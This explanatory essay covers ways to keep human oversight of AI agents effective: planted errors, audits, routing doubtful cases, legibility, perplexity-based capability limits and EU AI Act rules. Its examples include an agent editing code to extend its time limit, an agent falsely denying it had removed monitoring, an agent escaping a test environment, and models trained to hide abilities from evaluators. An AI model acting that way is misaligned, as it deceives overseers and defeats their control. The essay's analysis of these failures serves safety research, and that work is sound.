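Making an AI less accurate on purpose makes most sense if a rare failure would do far more damage than many ordinary mistakes. Suppose two assistants each do 10,000 tasks and do something harmful in 10 of them. The accurate one also makes 200 ordinary mistakes, and the weakened one makes 1,000. People check the accurate assistant lightly, catching 100 of its ordinary mistakes and three of its harmful acts. They check the weakened one closely, catching 800 ordinary mistakes and six harmful acts. With the weakened assistant, people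 therefore miss 100 more ordinary mistakes but three fewer harmful acts.

The weakened assistant leaves 200 ordinary mistakes in the finished work instead of 100, but four harmful acts instead of seven. It is the better choice if one harmful act does more damage than about 33 ordinary mistakes, which is plausible for an agent with access to a hospital's records or a company's accounts. The extra practice might also help people keep the skills they need to take over.

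The example assumes that people respond strongly to lower accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. The recruiter trial found no clear difference in accuracy between the two imperfect AIs, and in the diagram experiment, seeing many more errors made people only slightly less willing to use the AI.

Even if people did respond, the additional mistakes would hurt someone. In a hospital, some patients would get worse treatment because of errors the developer could have prevented. Accepting these errors might still be in the patients' interest if it lowered their own risk of a rare, serious failure, but not if it protected only other people. In either case, the patients have not agreed to it.

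Whether deliberate inaccuracy is dishonest depends on what users know. Dell'Acqua told his recruiters how accurate their AI was, and a company can sell a weaker model without deceiving anyone if it says the model is weaker. But a company deceives its users if it makes a system give answers that the company has reason to think are wrong and presents them as the best the system can give. It could avoid this by announcing that some share of the answers are wrong without saying which, but many customers would then choose a less careful competitor. The policy would therefore probably need a law or an agreement between companies.

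A developer can make an AI less accurate by using an older or smaller model, which still gives the best answers it can, or by training a strong model to give wrong answers in some cases. The most serious safety objection applies only to the second method, because it rewards the model for withholding what it can do. Evaluators measure a model's abilities by asking it to perform tasks, so if this training carried over to their tests, they would underestimate how dangerous the model was. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a similar problem with limits on AI ability and suggests that auditors might have to train a model further to bring out abilities that its developer had deliberately obscured.

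We don't know whether training an adviser to make mistakes would carry over to safety tests in this way. But a developer has little reason to take the risk, because it can instead add errors to some of a strong model's answers. The developer will know which answers it altered, so it can restore the originals once someone has checked the work. This gives people errors to find without leaving any of the added ones in the final product. A less accurate AI is still worth considering if it has another advantage, such as being easier to monitor or less able to do damage.

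### Planting known errors

Airports already do this with security officers, who check X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs that almost never appear. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds pre-recorded images of such items to the X-ray images of some bags, so that officers have something to find. The system tells officers how they did and records the share they detect. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

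The system addresses people's tendency to miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T in displays of 12 shapes, most of which resembled an L. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. Each student did the task once with only the real displays and once with 50 additional ones, and was told whether their answers to the additional displays were right. For about half the students, all 50 additional displays contained a T and were spread through the task. For the other students, 25 of the additional displays contained a T, and all 50 were shown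 together in the middle of the task.

Both arrangements helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. They also took longer to decide that a display contained no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. Researchers have also tried other remedies, such as making people wait before answering or showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at, but these did not remove the problem. Having a second person search gave mixed results.

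Later experiments showed that when students looked for both a T and an O, planting helped mainly with whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar-looking items, without making them inspect more of the display. The benefit seems to come from making a target appear more common, and does not depend on feedback alone. When the planted targets were spread through the first experiment, they raised the share of displays containing a T from 10% to 25%.

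Planted errors in an AI's work may therefore need to resemble the failures reviewers need to catch. If a company plants factual mistakes in an agent's reports, its reviewers may get better at finding factual mistakes but no better at noticing a false statement about what the agent did. Designers would have to produce realistic examples of misconduct, including kinds they have never seen. The case for making an AI deliberately less accurate is weaker for the same reason, because its ordinary mistakes would probably not resemble concealed misconduct either. But searching for letters on a screen is very different from checking an agent's records, so this needs testing with people who review AI systems.

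Planted errors must also look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional officers to rate 600 of the altered images from one European airport. The officers judged that 34% of such images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 8% for items added to a bag and 65% for items added to loose belongings in a tray. Officers who learn to recognise these flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Officers at this airport detected 88% of the planted items, but they may not detect real ones at the same rate.

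An AI company could have the same problem if its planted misconduct had a recognisable style. Reusing real incidents, as Yin, Su and Li propose for ordinary mistakes, would make the examples more realistic, but a company may have too few incidents of the most serious kinds. Planting errors in 5% of 10,000 tasks would also mean preparing 500 errors and removing them all before anyone used the work.

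### Paying for checks and auditing them

Employers can also reward people for checking, or inspect whether they did. Knowledge at Wharton advises organisations to reward oversight explicitly, because professional norms alone will not sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. The main difficulty is the contracting paradox, in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI improves. Bonuses also hardly changed people's accuracy in Holstein and colleagues' experiment, though they did change how much people relied on the AI.

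Audits look cheaper because the employer can inspect a sample. In the example with 10 harmful acts in 10,000 tasks, the reviewer approves about 9,000 tasks, including four harmful ones. An auditor who re-examines 500 of those approvals at random has about a 20% chance of drawing any of the four, and may not recognise it. Most audits would therefore find nothing wrong, whether or not the reviewer had been careful.

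Planted errors give auditors a better measure of reviewers than effort does. If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted errors, the auditor can estimate the reviewer's true detection rate for errors of that kind to within about 14 percentage points. Auditors could measure effort by recording how long reviewers spend on each task or whether they open the agent's log, but people can open a log without reading it, and some participants in Holstein and colleagues' experiment gamed a bonus for independent work.

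Audits can still help a company learn from known failures, but an audit alone may come too late to prevent the damage. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, recommends that organisations using AI agents insist on access to incident records, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures. The report treats auditing after the fact as one of three practices, along with monitoring an agent while it works and "steering" it, which means setting its tasks, limits and permissions before it starts.

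### Sending people only the doubtful cases

If the AI handles clear cases by itself, people can spend their time on the cases where they are most likely to find an error. In the fact-checking experiments, this division of work was slightly more accurate than leaving every case to the AI. Hiding the AI's assessment of the remaining cases added little accuracy.

Selecting doubtful cases for people to check also makes errors more common among the cases they see. In the trial with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the AI checker misjudged about 12% of all sentences but about 40% of the 280 it was least sure of. If the research on rare targets applies here, people should find it easier to stay alert when 40% of the verdicts are wrong than when 12% are.

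The same figures show a drawback. The checker made about 236 errors, about 111 of them on the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125, more than half, were on sentences that no person would have checked. This may be acceptable for ordinary fact-checking, since the combined result was still more accurate than the AI alone. It is much harder to accept if one unchecked error could be catastrophic.

Low confidence is also an unreliable sign of misconduct. In the October trial, Sonnet wrongly approved some unsafe robot tasks, and a rule based on its consistency classed them as clear cases. A system that concealed a failure might also report high confidence. Designers can partly protect against this by having people check a random sample of clear cases and every case where a mistake would be hard to undo.

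Some agents already ask for permission before they delete files or take other consequential actions. Passi and Singh point out that an agent loses much of its practical value if users have to review everything it does. If almost all requests deserve approval, reviewers could also become less careful, for the same reason that people miss rare targets.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

A system could record a person's answer before showing them the AI's. That first answer could not be copied from the AI, so it would remain independent evidence even if the person later changed their mind. In the October trial, people working alone corrected many more of Sonnet's errors than people who had seen its suggestions.

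The simplest use is to send cases where the person and the AI disagree to a second reviewer. For every 1,000 items in that trial, only the people were right on 127 and only Sonnet was right on 155. The reviewer would therefore have at least 282 disagreements to settle, and Sonnet would be right in slightly more than half of those 282. This may be worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, but it saves no labour on the first judgement because a person still has to do every case in full.

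Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice does not always improve the final decision. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' studies often kept their own wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI's correct one. A review of clinical studies found that clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output alongside the case. An organisation that wants the most accurate decisions today may therefore prefer to show the advice immediately. One that wants to find out where its AI fails has more reason to collect independent judgements first.

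The method becomes less useful the more the AI outperforms the people checking it. On Microsoft's very hard diagnostic cases, if the AI's errors were unrelated to the doctor's, the AI would be right in about nine of every ten disagreements in which either was right. People also cannot do 10,000 programming tasks themselves to check an agent's work. They could instead list beforehand which files and systems each task should affect. Comparing that list with a record of what the agent changed would catch some kinds of misconduct.

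### Training for handoffs and legibility

People can take over from an AI only if they can understand what it has done so far. Tandem training made handoffs between two small models possible with almost no loss of accuracy, while training for checkable answers reduced accuracy much more. There is little evidence about how much either kind of training helps people.

Reading an agent's work can reveal more than reading its results. Passi and Singh describe an example from 2024, when Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system that ran its own experiments under a time limit. When some experiments ran too long, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The result of such an experiment could look normal, so someone who checked only the result might never learn that the system had broken a rule.

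Yet an agent's account can be easy to follow and still be false. The OpenAI agent, for example, clearly but falsely stated that it had not removed the monitoring. Training an agent to explain itself well could even make a false account more convincing, just as explanations in the adviser experiments persuaded people to accept wrong answers. Reviewers therefore need to compare the agent's account with a record that the agent cannot edit, such as a log kept by separate software.

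Complete logs can be too long for anyone to read. Passi and Singh recommend that developers make it easier to trace a final output back to the steps that produced it, and show users the details that suit the task and the users' expertise. The risk is that developers may leave out the details that would reveal a failure.

### Making strengths and weaknesses predictable

In the box-sorting game, people did better when they knew which errors to expect. A developer can preserve this knowledge by choosing updates that mostly remove old errors, usually with little loss of accuracy. Language models' errors are much harder to predict, because a model that fails one question may answer close variants of it correctly.

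Designers can make an agent's actions more predictable by restricting what it can do, even if its errors remain unpredictable. An agent without access to a company's payment system cannot send money by mistake. The surrounding software has to enforce these restrictions, because instructions may fail. ABC News reports that in both of OpenAI's October cases, the agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. But restrictions make an agent less useful, and a capable agent may find ways around them.

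People who know that an AI is reliable in one area will reasonably look for errors elsewhere, so a failure in that area is especially likely to go unnoticed. A system trying to avoid detection would be safest misbehaving there. People therefore need to check some of the AI's strongest work at random, even if they almost never find an error.

### Limiting how far AI can exceed people

Another approach is to limit the AI itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they would let the limits rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards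 before passing each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a measure that companies could share, and published OpenAI's own figures. For each token in a sample of text, let *p* be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

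perplexity = *e*^(average of −ln *p*)

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it ½ has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss, and usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text.

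Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that pretraining loss does not capture what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives examples from OpenAI's older models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 compared with 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

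Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make the measured loss worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, and a single such token in the test text would make the perplexity infinite. Auditors would easily spot this trick but might miss subtler ones.

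The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of behaviour that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. The findings on legibility strengthen this objection. Rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to judge, so a limit meant to keep AI within people's ability to monitor it could lead to models that are harder to monitor.

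Larsen and colleagues add that companies might keep discovering better training methods without using them, which would allow a sudden jump if the limit ended or a company broke it. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, because it would gain time and set a standard that companies could improve. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

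The findings on weaker partners give this proposal only limited support. They show that people's ability to correct an AI can fall while average accuracy stays the same, so it makes sense to require evidence about human monitoring before deploying a more capable system. They also suggest that people add little when the AI is far more accurate than they are. A shared limit would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, which is one of the main objections to a company weakening its own product. OpenAI, which paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a closed test environment, describes that disadvantage as real.

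But the experiments do not show that a less capable AI would be easier to check. In chess, the weak program was a bad senior partner even for a copy of itself, and the senior partners that worked well had been designed for their junior partners. In the oversight trials, nobody varied the assistant's accuracy. None of the experiments involved a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, which is the kind of system the limits are meant for.

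Perplexity also does not measure people's ability to monitor a model. A more direct test would plant failures in a new model's work and count how many its human reviewers find. If they found all of 29 planted failures, a company could be 95% confident that they detect more than 90% of failures of that kind. The test would not cover failures nobody had thought to plant, so it could only supplement other measures. Kaplan also wants companies to track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that progress in monitoring deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

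### What the law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and some medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it and stop it. EU lawmakers agreed changes in 2026 that postpone the start of this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

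Article 14 also requires that the design enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. But awareness may not be enough. In the photograph experiments, people who knew that their AI was overconfident became too suspicious of its good advice. People can also know that an AI makes mistakes and still fail to recognise a particular mistake.

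The Act has a stronger rule for systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches and their errors were unrelated, both would confirm only 9% of false matches. The figure would be higher if both found the same faces hard to tell apart.

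Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must state that level in the instructions. A company would not have to use the most accurate model available, but if it deliberately made its system less accurate, it would have to explain why the result was still appropriate. Many of the agents that write software inside AI companies would fall outside the high-risk rules.

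Passi and Singh argue that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough to make an AI agent safe. They studied how scientists in a computational biology laboratory test agents on ordinary research tasks, and concluded that effective oversight requires people to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, control its behaviour and intervene in time. A pause button, for example, is useful only if people can tell when something has gone wrong.

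They also warn that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and the remaining failures are less obvious. The fieldwork did not measure this, but the warning agrees with older research on automation. They propose dividing responsibility: developers should make agents easier to inspect and control, and organisations that use them should give overseers enough time, training and authority. Otherwise, the person nominally in charge may take the blame for a failure they had no realistic chance of preventing.

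Most of these conditions resemble those in Article 14, which also concerns what overseers are able to do. Neither set of conditions specifies a minimum share of failures that overseers must catch. The EU's airport security rules do set such a standard for screeners, and planted threats make it possible to test whether screeners meet it.
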